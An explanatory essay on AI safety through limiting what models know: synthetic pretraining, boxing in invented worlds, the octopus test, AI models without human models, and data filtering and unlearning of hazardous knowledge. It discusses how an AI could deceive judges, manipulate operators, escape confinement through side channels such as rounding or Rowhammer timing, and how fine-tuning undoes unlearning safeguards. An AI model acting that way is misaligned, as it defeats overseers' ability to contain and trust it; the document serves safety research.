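Prediction from tables is a clearer case of economic value. Firms keep customer records in tables and want to predict, for instance, which customers will cancel next month. TabPFN is a neural network for such predictions, and its training data consisted of millions of artificial tables, according to *Real-TabPFN* (2025). A user gives it rows with known answers and a row with a missing answer, and it predicts the missing answer without further training.

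*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces newer models of this type, gives the formula that such networks learn to approximate:

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

Here D is the set of rows with known answers, x\* is the new row, y\* is its missing answer, and φ is a process that might have produced the table. The formula weights each process by how plausible it is given the known rows, then averages the predictions. All the facts about the firm's customers come from D. *Relational In-Context Learning via Synthetic Pre-training with Structural Prior* (2026) reports that TabPFN achieved state-of-the-art results from small numbers of examples without training on real data, and that many later studies confirmed this. Researchers have since extended the approach to time series and networks of connected items. This is strong evidence that a system can do paid work even if its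 training data contain no real-world facts.

However, artificial tables still depend partly on our world. The designers decide which processes φ to include and how likely each one is, and *Seldon TFM family* notes that the network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones. Designers with years of experience with real tables can build some of that knowledge into the generator. Real data also adds information that the generators miss. *Real-TabPFN* continued TabPFN's training on real tables, which improved its predictions on a collection of 29 small datasets.

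The language experiment had a similar leak, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random generator by how well the resulting model did on natural language. This leak is small, since even choosing among a million settings would pass on at most 20 bits, too little to store a person's name and address. It is harder to say how much the designers' general knowledge of language contributed to the generator before tuning.

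Cowsik and colleagues removed most of this human design. They started with two networks with random weights, a generator and a learner, and repeated three steps:

1. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language that can, in principle, express any computation.
2. A computer runs the programs, and the learner practises predicting their output.
3. The generator receives a reward for programs that would move the learner's weights along the path of its recent learning.

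The reward is meant to avoid favoring programs that are merely difficult to predict. A program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as possible, but the learner gains nothing from it.

Neither network trained on any natural data, although the researchers used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and melodies improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power for self-play. Progress was much slower with programs drawn at random from the same language. The generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could also reverse a string or look up a stored item almost perfectly. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear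 whether any of these results would hold at a commercially interesting size.

To explain their results, Cowsik and colleagues propose that a model's prediction error L has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has (facts about one particular world) and D_u is the amount of universal structure it has learned, such as copying and recursion. The other letters are constants. Self-play increases D_u and shrinks the last term, but it leaves D_c unchanged, so the error cannot fall below a certain floor. The formula is only a proposed explanation, but it agrees with the independence inequality. More computing power can make the system better at using facts, but the facts themselves have to come from the world.

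*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports similar results without self-play. A model trained on the output of random computations could predict some real-world data it had never seen. Larger models did better, and later training on real data went faster.

Some "zero data" experiments are much weaker evidence. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents its own tasks and solves them while an external environment checks the answers. No person supplies tasks, but the model can already know a lot before it starts. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied the method on versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had already learned from large amounts of human-written code and text. Cowsik and colleagues note that most earlier self-play research on language models also started from pretrained ones. Such experiments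 may show that a system that already knows about our world can improve without new human examples, but they don't show that a system without that knowledge could learn to reason this way.

### Abstract data as preparation for human text

In another group of experiments, researchers train one model on abstract data and then on human text, train a second on text alone, and compare them to see how much the abstract training helps. Both models have been trained on a great deal of human writing before they are compared, so the results measure how much of a language model's skill is general, not the economic value of a model that knows nothing about the world.

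The first stage can be very short. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. After about 2 million tokens of this data, a model needed only 55 percent of the usual amount of web text to reach the same prediction error. The figure was 67 percent for computer code and, after about 10 million abstract tokens, 86 percent for mathematics. In very small models that never saw human text, practice with balanced brackets, followed by training on the task itself, raised accuracy at finding one item among 30 pairs from 10 to 98 percent. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the most helpful abstract data for each such task, so it came from the structure of the data.

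Cellular automata can serve the same purpose. These are grids of cells that repeatedly change state according to the states of their neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states per cell and generated a new random rule for each sequence. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, since those were too predictable. After 164 million tokens of this data, models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters learned from text 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Their final perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 4 to 6 percent lower. Reasoning improved unevenly. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent, but with four attempts, the score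 on a broader set of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent.

A small difference in perplexity can accompany larger differences in particular skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. Its perplexity was only about 1 percent lower than that of a model trained on text alone, but its average accuracy on 17 language tasks was 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the text-only model. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of abstract training somewhat, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with such training had reached 80 percent.

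The kind of abstract data matters. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained small models to keep track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. After then training on text, the models scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Training on a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first, produced no such gain, and neither did training on the stack after the text.

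Two other studies suggest that the benefits are smaller or less reliable than these results imply. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gave each model the same total computing power and found that spending part of it on abstract data was never better than spending all of it on natural language. The study tested four kinds of abstract data, including brackets and cellular automata, on models with up to 881 million parameters. Even when text was scarce, rereading the same 100 million tokens produced better predictions of new text than any abstract data did. When abstract training received extra computing power instead of a share of the total, it helped at first, but the gains were gone by a billion tokens of text.

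The other study, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), repeated earlier work on brackets. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) had found that a moderate amount of training on brackets helped a model learn English, while too much did harm. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out that its best-known result, a 33 percent saving in training tokens, came from a single run. They trained models in six languages and ran each set-up three times with different random starting conditions. For the smallest models, 20 of the 48 set-ups gave a gain in all three runs, 6 gave a loss in all three, and the other 22 were mixed. English did unusually well, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 set-ups.

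These studies only partly contradict one another. Stern and colleagues did not test logical derivations or the stack task, and they mainly measured how well models predict text, which may miss gains in particular skills. But nobody has yet shown that abstract data can replace a large share of the text used to train a leading language model. A model trained only on abstract data cannot answer questions about film directors unless someone supplies the facts, and probably not even then without much more training. For work that depends on broad knowledge of people and language, most of the evidence supports the critics.

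### The version of the argument that survives

Most paid work depends on facts about our world. A system trained only on world-independent data lacks those facts at first, but it can still have economic value because the buyer can supply them. For example, TabPFN makes predictions about a firm's real customers from rows that the firm provides, and a scheduling program can save money without knowing what the factory makes.

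A system that knows nothing about our world cannot give its users any fact missing from their input. It can be useful only when they can write down enough of the problem at a reasonable cost and the remaining calculation is hard enough to be worth paying for.

Many jobs meet these conditions only in part. When engineers design a faster computer chip, they can specify exactly the problem of placing a million components so that the wires between them are as short as possible, and a system ignorant of the world could be very good at solving it. The rest of the job requires knowledge of how chip factories work, which tools and materials are available, and what customers want. Engineers could try to put all of that in the input, but it would take a long time and they would surely leave things out. It would also give the system much of the knowledge that its developers had kept from it. A guarantee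 based on ignorance would then no longer apply, although it would still cover the same system when it only placed components.

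## Training on artificial worlds or without knowledge of people

Designers who want to rely on a system's ignorance have to decide what it must never learn and what work it can do without that knowledge. Some would hide all information about our world, including its physics. Others would hide only information about people, because an AI that does not know how people think will find it hard to deceive them.

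### An invented world

Developers could keep a model ignorant of our world by training it only on text about an invented one. Today's language models would write a huge body of this text, giving the invented world its own geography, history and science. The new model could learn to use language and to reason, but its weights would contain no facts about our governments, our computers or the people who run it. When it had real work to do, its operators would put only the facts it needed in its input. The full scheme also includes monitoring, because a superintelligence would probably work out eventually that the world was invented.

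The scheme only makes some harms harder for a model to cause deliberately. It does not prove safety or bound the probability of harm. A superintelligence might manipulate its operators through many small steps, none of them suspicious on its own. To choose steps that work together, it would need accurate knowledge of the operators, which this model would lack. The scheme does not hide general ideas such as deception or escape, since a capable model could probably work those out.

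Training an AI on a wholly invented world is safer than training it on a description of ours with a few facts removed, because the remaining facts can reveal the missing ones. A physicist who knew everything except relativity, for example, would keep finding measurements that did not fit, and these would point to the missing theory. A mistake in an invented world need not point to anything real. If its books disagree about the tides, a reader may infer that the books contain a mistake, but not that our Moon exists.

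The greater danger is that the text carries traces of the models that wrote it, which learned from human writing. If the inhabitants of the invented world count in tens, a model trained on the text could infer that they probably have ten fingers. It would also learn a good deal about people by learning to predict inhabitants who flatter their superiors and hold grudges. Current AI models can sometimes identify an author from a few sentences, so a stronger model might reconstruct a lot from such traces.

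Developers could use each generation of models to clean the text for the next. But a model can only recognise traces of our world if it knows what our world looks like, and a model that knows this could also leave traces on purpose. A model trained only on text from the invented world would lack the knowledge to do that, but it also couldn't tell which oddities come from our world. It would have to remove every pattern that the invented world's rules don't explain, which is much harder and might remove structure that makes the text worth learning from. Today's models, which know our world, would still have to write the first version.

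A weaker AI that knows our world could help people use a stronger AI that doesn't, by deciding which facts the stronger one needs. If a city wants to know where to put its ambulance stations, the weaker AI can turn the map into a list of travel times and expected emergencies. The stronger AI can then choose the best sites without knowing what an ambulance is. But if the city wants to know why its ambulance crews keep resigning, the weaker AI has to explain pay, exhaustion and family life, and the quality of that explanation will limit the quality of the stronger AI's answer.

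Supporters of the scheme hope to use such models to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. This task is an awkward choice because the operators would have to supply detailed facts about human brains.

Theft would also end the protection, because someone who stole the weights could give the model an encyclopaedia and run it with no restrictions. The model's ignorance would delay the thief, though perhaps not for long, given how much Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's small model learned from a few books' worth of text. An ordinary model would be more immediately useful to a thief, since its weights already contain the facts. But if developers rely on a model's ignorance and build a more powerful one than they would otherwise have dared to, its theft could do more damage than the theft of an ordinary model.

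Even if the scheme works for one model, other developers can keep training on real data. Stopping them would mean giving up almost every current use of AI. Supporters reply that developers could recover many of these uses by giving the model facts as needed, but this would take considerable effort and result in a less convenient product.

*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) records a change of mind about boxing, which means confining an AI to a sealed environment. The post still describes boxing as technically promising, because even a superintelligence would find it hard to anticipate many independent defences that it knew little about. It gives up on the idea because developers won't use it. Microsoft had already connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through its search engine Bing, and free software let anyone with a few graphics cards do the same with an open model.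 The post predicts that developers will let far more capable systems send requests to the internet even during training.

### The octopus test

An invented world can leak facts about ours without anyone noticing, so developers need a test for what data a model may be trained on. David Dalrymple, who later led the work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes one in *Side-channels*. The training inputs must be just as likely in our universe as in one where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. A model trained only on such inputs cannot learn particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

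Bayes' rule shows why. Let H be our world, O the octopus universe and D everything the model sees in training. Then

P(H | D) / P(O | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | O)] × [P(H) / P(O)].

If the data pass the test, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, so training does not change the odds between the two worlds, however intelligent the model is. The independence inequality places the same limit on the system's actions.

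If some detail of the data is twice as likely in our world as in the octopus universe, that detail doubles the odds that the data came from our world. Twenty independent details of this kind multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million.

Dalrymple's best example of data that pass is self-play in Go, where the program needs only the rules. Even Go may not pass perfectly, since octopuses might not have chosen a 19 × 19 board, but a program can't learn about viruses from the size of the board. He also suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics with semi-rigid objects of random shapes, which is riskier but more useful for engineering. A system trained in the simulator might learn to design a latch or stack crates, but it would not know which drugs bind to which proteins.

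The model could also get information from the computer it runs on. Dalrymple would therefore run the training deterministically, using error-correcting memory and no clock, network connection, or source of randomness. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs, so its output cannot depend on the machine's surroundings. Blockchain programs already have to run this way because many computers must get the same results.

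Commenters on the post doubt that developers could close every channel, and they give rounding as one example. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 gives 10¹⁶, whereas 10¹⁶ + (1 + 1) gives 10¹⁶ + 2. A program that adds up a long list can therefore detect something about how the machine divides the work among its processors. One reply is that aliens would probably also choose binary numbers and similar rounding. Someone in the discussion also guesses that at least 10 percent of alien computers would share one particular feature of our arithmetic, in which case that feature reveals at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

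Memory errors are another possible channel. Dalrymple cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimates that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults is therefore between 0.0002 and 0.06. A bit flipped by a cosmic ray also contains no useful information about life on Earth.

These figures are less informative about errors that a program causes deliberately. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program writes to one part of memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring part. A commenter suggests that the program could use the number of writes needed as a crude clock, which would reopen other known channels. Nobody in the discussion shows that this would work, but the normal fault rate does not rule it out.

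Even perfect determinism would only stop information from entering the machine. The machine would still give off heat and radio noise that an outsider could measure, and people would still read its output. An AI that knew nothing about its readers could influence them, though it would have little idea what effect it was having.

### Team A and Team B

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous Noosphere89, builds on Dalrymple's argument. It predicts that an AI has no chance of learning virology if the data contain none, and claims that this protection does not reduce performance. Dalrymple had claimed only that deterministic training need not be noticeably slower. That is plausible, but restricting the data reduces performance much more.

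Suppose Team A has an AI that understands people and their language, technology and economy, while Team B has an AI that knows nothing about them. Team B's AI may be just as good at every task it can attempt, but it can't attempt many others. If Team A's AI can do 80 jobs out of 100 and Team B's can do 5, the alignment tax is zero on the shared jobs but 75/80, or about 94 percent, on the whole list.

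Team B could try to recover some of those jobs by teaching its AI about technology, on the theory that engineering is as harmless as Go. It might add the economy too, but neither subject passes the octopus test. The chemical industry would make different products if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and an underwater economy would have no demand for raincoats. Team B would therefore have to drop the guarantee that its AI knows nothing specific to our world and argue separately that each new subject is safe.

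For example, the strict test rules out most of chip design. Team B could train its AI to place components using random circuits, which octopuses might use too, but the rest of the job depends on facts that fail the test. Team A's AI could do the whole job, and a sufficiently capable one could also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for the permits.

It is reasonable to conclude that Team B's AI is irrelevant if it has to compete for most jobs, but less so if a few narrow jobs turn out to matter a great deal. Nobody has named a convincing example of such a job. For instance, no proposed solution to the alignment problem is held up by the lack of a better arrangement of components. Team B may get more value from studying its AI than from using it.

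### A test bed for alignment methods

Researchers would like to test alignment methods on a capable AI before anyone relies on those methods. A failed experiment could be dangerous if the AI has a working knowledge of the internet, because the AI would be hard to contain. Team B's AI is easier to contain, so it might be valuable for testing even if nobody would ever pay for its work.

In a simulated sandbox, researchers test AI agents by raising them in a world that has no computers, laboratories or internet, and observing how they treat one another. The researchers hide from the agents that their world is simulated, along with most of the concepts they would need to plan an escape. An agent that has never heard of employees or the internet can't easily plan to talk an employee into giving it internet access, as an ordinary AI might. Supporters claim only that such a sandbox could contain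 agents of roughly human ability, not that it could contain any superintelligence.

The agents might still suspect that they live in a simulation. This suspicion is more likely to distort the test results than to help them escape, because an agent that thinks someone is watching may behave better than it otherwise would. The agents' ignorance of how developers evaluate AI should reduce this problem.

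The value of a test bed depends on the decisions it improves. Suppose a developer must choose between two alignment methods, each equally likely to be the one that works. If choosing the wrong one causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 500. A test that picks the right method 80 percent of the time reduces the expected loss to 200, so it is worth up to 300, even if the tested system has produced nothing anyone would buy.

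The weak point is that the 80 percent has to apply to the system the developer eventually deploys. A method may make an agent honest when the agent does not know who its developers are, but fail on a system that knows them and has read about the method. If so, the test would mislead the developer about the case that matters most. A failure in the sandbox is more informative than a success, because a method that cannot align even an ignorant agent is unlikely to work on one with more opportunities to deceive. Researchers could check how well the results carry over by giving the agents facts in stages, though each stage would weaken the containment.

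### Leaving out people

A developer who thinks keeping a system completely ignorant sacrifices too much might withhold only information about people. The system could learn chemistry and engineering but would have no human model (an internal representation of how people think, what they want and how they react). *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several reasons to work on such systems.

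They worry most about whether people can check an AI's work. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people judge its designs for imaginary cities before trusting it with the real one. Say half of its designs are good, and the judges approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent.

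Now suppose the AI has learned what the judges like and makes its bad designs look as convincing as its good ones. The judges approve 90 percent of both, and an approved design has only a 50 percent chance of being good. The AI need not intend to fool anyone. If its training rewards approval, it will learn whatever earns approval, whether or not its designs are good.

Leaving out human models does not remove this problem entirely. When the judges reject a design, the developers change the system and try again until a design passes. If the judges miss 10 percent of bad designs and the developers produce ten bad versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from an AI with a human model, because it acts only when the developers revise the system, while the AI can look for convincing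 designs all the time.

Human models may also make programming errors more dangerous. An error could reverse the sign of an AI's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one whose objective was a detailed account of what people want might pursue what they most want to avoid. Even if the objective is right, anyone who knows that the AI cares about certain people could threaten them to influence it.

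Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, in which case running it could wrong someone. Because people pursue goals, a system that has to predict them may also develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

Oversight may be a better reason than any of these. If a physics system is never supposed to think about people, an overseer who could read its internal states would only have to check whether it was doing so. The overseer's task is harder if the system legitimately needs to think about people, because they have to distinguish understanding a person from planning to manipulate them. The two may look almost the same in the system's internal states, and current tools cannot reliably tell them apart.

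### Whether a system without human models can be useful

Kumar and Garrabrant name some approaches that need no human model, including certain oracles, confinement, and impact measures, which limit how much an AI changes the world. A natural reply is that the arguments for these approaches concern only safety. To be useful, an AI has to do what somebody wants, and it needs information about what that is. Each bit of information halves the range of possible behaviours, so picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits. "Avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits, and even a rock satisfies it by doing nothing. A system with enough bits to serve people well would have a human model, even if nobody meant to give it one.

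This reply is convincing for a personal assistant, which has to guess what its user would like in thousands of unforeseen situations, but less so for a task that people can specify completely. Twenty bits identifying the cheapest factory schedule reveal almost nothing about how to flatter the manager. People can turn their wishes into an exact objective themselves, and the system then needs only that objective.

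The main dispute is how far developers can keep knowledge of people out of a system and still make it useful. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models well. Exact objectives tend to omit things that people care about, and nobody knows how to automate writing correct ones without a system that understands people. Some tasks also inherently involve people. A good transit design, for example, depends on when people travel and how far they will walk. Even abstract puzzles contain hints about the people who wrote them.

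Solving an exactly specified task doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that can manufacture objects with atomic precision. Its owners could make extraordinary things, but they would still have to decide what to make and prevent others from misusing the technology.

Human oversight creates a further difficulty because it can teach a system about people. A system that learns to solve equations receives almost no information about people if a program checks its solutions. But if human experts grade each step of its reasoning, the system also learns which steps they find persuasive and which errors they overlook. Such grades could be the main source of knowledge about people for a system that does physics, though they would add little to what a system that sells insurance already has to know.

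Developers can avoid this by grading only the results, but that gives them less control over how the system reasons. It may reach correct answers by methods that nobody understands and that fail in new situations. Withholding human feedback therefore reduces the risk of manipulation but increases the risk of unintended reasoning. Which risk is larger probably depends on how well developers can inspect the system's reasoning. If they can inspect it well, the benefits of human feedback likely outweigh the risk from the information it reveals to the system.

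### An AI confined to science and engineering

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a design of this kind called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can do valuable science with little or no knowledge of people. It learned from proteins that exist in our world, so it would fail the octopus test. Withholding knowledge of people from a system gives some protection against manipulation, but none against someone who uses the system's biological knowledge to design a weapon. Preventing both harms this way would mean withholding knowledge of biology too, which would rule out much of medicine.

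Hubinger compares proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment means that the training objective is one people would want a system to pursue, and inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues it. Training competitiveness is the cost of producing the system compared with the alternatives, and performance competitiveness is how well the finished system performs.

STEM AI probably has trouble with both kinds of competitiveness. Current models learn much of their reasoning from human writing, and a system that had to learn general reasoning by trial and error might cost far more to train. The system might be excellent at physics, but it could not handle customers, negotiate a contract or understand a vague request. AlphaFold avoided much of this difficulty because its task was narrow and researchers could train it on many known protein structures.

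A system could fall short on most jobs and still meet the strategic standard if it made one decisive advance, such as a way to scan a living brain in detail or to build much better computers. But its users would have to decide how to turn the advance into protection against dangerous AI. They would need to predict how governments, rival companies and the public would respond, and the system could not help with that.

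The safety argument is most plausible for a system somewhat better than people at science. Such a system might want to deceive its developers but know too little about people to do it well. A far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, discover that people control them, and quickly learn about people from any information it could reach.

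## Removing selected dangerous knowledge during training

Developers can also teach a model almost everything but leave out one dangerous subject, such as how to make a biological weapon. This sacrifices much less capability than hiding the whole world or everything about people. If a model that could do 80 jobs out of 100 loses one of them because it knows no virology, its alignment tax is 1/80, or 1.25 percent, compared with about 94 percent for Team B's AI.

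The guarantee is also narrower, because a model that knows no virology can still write malware or mislead its users. It may also be able to work out some of the missing virology from the neighbouring subjects it does know. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training data that a filter has approved as harmless.

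### Unlearning

The most direct approach is unlearning, in which developers train a model as usual and then try to remove the knowledge. A leading method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the finished model a little further on two sets of text. This training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, and keeps the activity close to what it was before on other text. Circuit breaking, a similar method, pushes the activity in a direction unrelated to the original one.

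These methods cost little because developers don't have to train a new model, but anyone who has the weights can easily undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on text of their choice. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently defeat existing safeguards of this kind. The knowledge returns so quickly that most of it was probably still in the weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most exposed because their developers cannot monitor how people use them or take back the copies.

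Even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

### Filtering whole documents

Data filtering removes the unwanted material before the model can learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep out knowledge that might help someone develop a biological weapon. Their filter has two stages:

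1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92 percent of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents that score above a chosen threshold leave the training data.

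The second stage keeps harmless text that the blocklist caught, since a word such as "pathogen" appears in advice on washing salad as well as in research on viruses. Running the small model took less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did. For their strictest model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 percent of the main training text.

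O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions about harmless biology that is closely related to the dangerous kind. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original test, always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, which presents the options separately and compares the probability the model assigns to each. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking suppressed slightly more knowledge than filtering did.

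The filtered models showed no clear loss of ability outside biology in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge close to what was removed with high-school and college biology questions, which can show whether a model still knows how cells work but are a poor guide to whether it could help a vaccine researcher.

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on scientific text of the kind they had tried to filter out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

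An attempt to strengthen this protection failed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of the roughly 24,000 documents used to build the blocklist and added them to the training data. They hoped that correct information would be harder to teach to a model trained on falsehoods than to one that had learned nothing about the subject. Instead, training on the false versions often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

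The filter also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classifier catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous. It therefore removes about 127 harmless documents for every 100 hazardous ones (100 × 56/44). O'Brien and colleagues made up for the lost text by training the filtered models twice on some of the remaining text.

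That may be harder for developers who are already running short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained for long enough benefit even from text that quality filters would discard. The study concerned quality rather than safety, but it suggests that removing 8 percent of documents could hurt the performance of the largest models more than it hurt that of these models.

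### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard an article on indoor farming as a whole, even if only one sentence mentions salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a test of truly dangerous abilities. The method has three steps:

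1. The researchers label a sample of text with the help of an existing language model, some of whose internal features they can interpret. They mark a token as medical if at least two medical features respond strongly to it, then extend the label to adjacent tokens that produce any medical response. This way the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
2. They train a small classifier on these labels and run it over the whole training text.
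3. While the new model trains, it gets no practice at predicting the medical tokens. In a stricter version, called removal, a blank also replaces each of these tokens, so the model never reads them.

With removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When the researchers filtered whole documents instead, the difference was only about 30-fold. Their training runs covered a roughly 100-fold range of computing power, so the 7,000 figure probably relies on extrapolation below the smallest run. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

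The models lost a little ability in biology and showed no noticeable decline in other sciences or the humanities. The researchers also trained 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. Token filtering therefore improves the Pareto frontier, the set of options from which a developer cannot gain more safety without giving up usefulness.

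The method's effect shrank quickly as the researchers deliberately added more labelling errors, and even the best classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11 percent of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing every token that looks even slightly medical, but the model then loses more of its general ability.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses.

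### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters give no protection against the material they miss. Shilov and colleagues try to make such mistakes less harmful by reserving a part of the network for the unwanted subject and deleting that part after training. They call the method Selective Gradient Masking, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developers reserve a small part of each layer. In the main experiment, this was 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.
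2. They sort the training text into text that is clearly on the unwanted subject, text that is clearly on something else, and text they are unsure about.
3. When the model trains on the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. On uncertain text, the whole network trains normally.
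4. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because the network tends to learn from unlabelled text on the unwanted subject in the reserved part anyway. Once that part has specialised, the network relies on it for much of its prediction of such text, so further training on the subject changes mainly the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different kinds of text pushed each part of the network to change.

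The researchers first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20 percent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With a data filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leak shrank as the researchers increased the model from 8 to 64 million parameters.

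In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues used gradient masking to remove biology, which made up about 3.7 percent of the text, from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. A narrow filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. In the neighbouring subjects, the model did better than the strictly filtered one but worse than the narrowly filtered one. Gradient masking also reduced general performance by as much as training with about 5 percent less computing power would.

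This is weaker evidence than the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, because Shilov and colleagues used models too small to answer difficult questions. They could measure only how well the models predicted text, and they present the results as a proof of concept.

### How hard the knowledge is to restore

All three methods withstand fine-tuning better than unlearning does. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the narrow filter, and 350 after either the strict filter or gradient masking. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

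There is probably a limit to how much protection such methods can give, because teaching a model a new subject should not take much more text than it would have taken in the original training. The Wikipedia text contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion), and after gradient masking, an attacker needed 92 million tokens to catch up, so the model had evidently lost most of the biology it would have known. But a dangerous subject is usually a tiny part of a model's training data, so an attacker can add it with a tiny fraction of the original training.

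In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how removing viral proteins from the training data affects a model's abilities. Protein language models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. The filtered models, which had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, were worse than unfiltered models at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting other proteins. Larger models are usually better at predicting how a mutation affects a protein. With filtering, the gain from the smallest to the largest model was only 36 percent of the gain without filtering for viral proteins, but 99 percent for other proteins.

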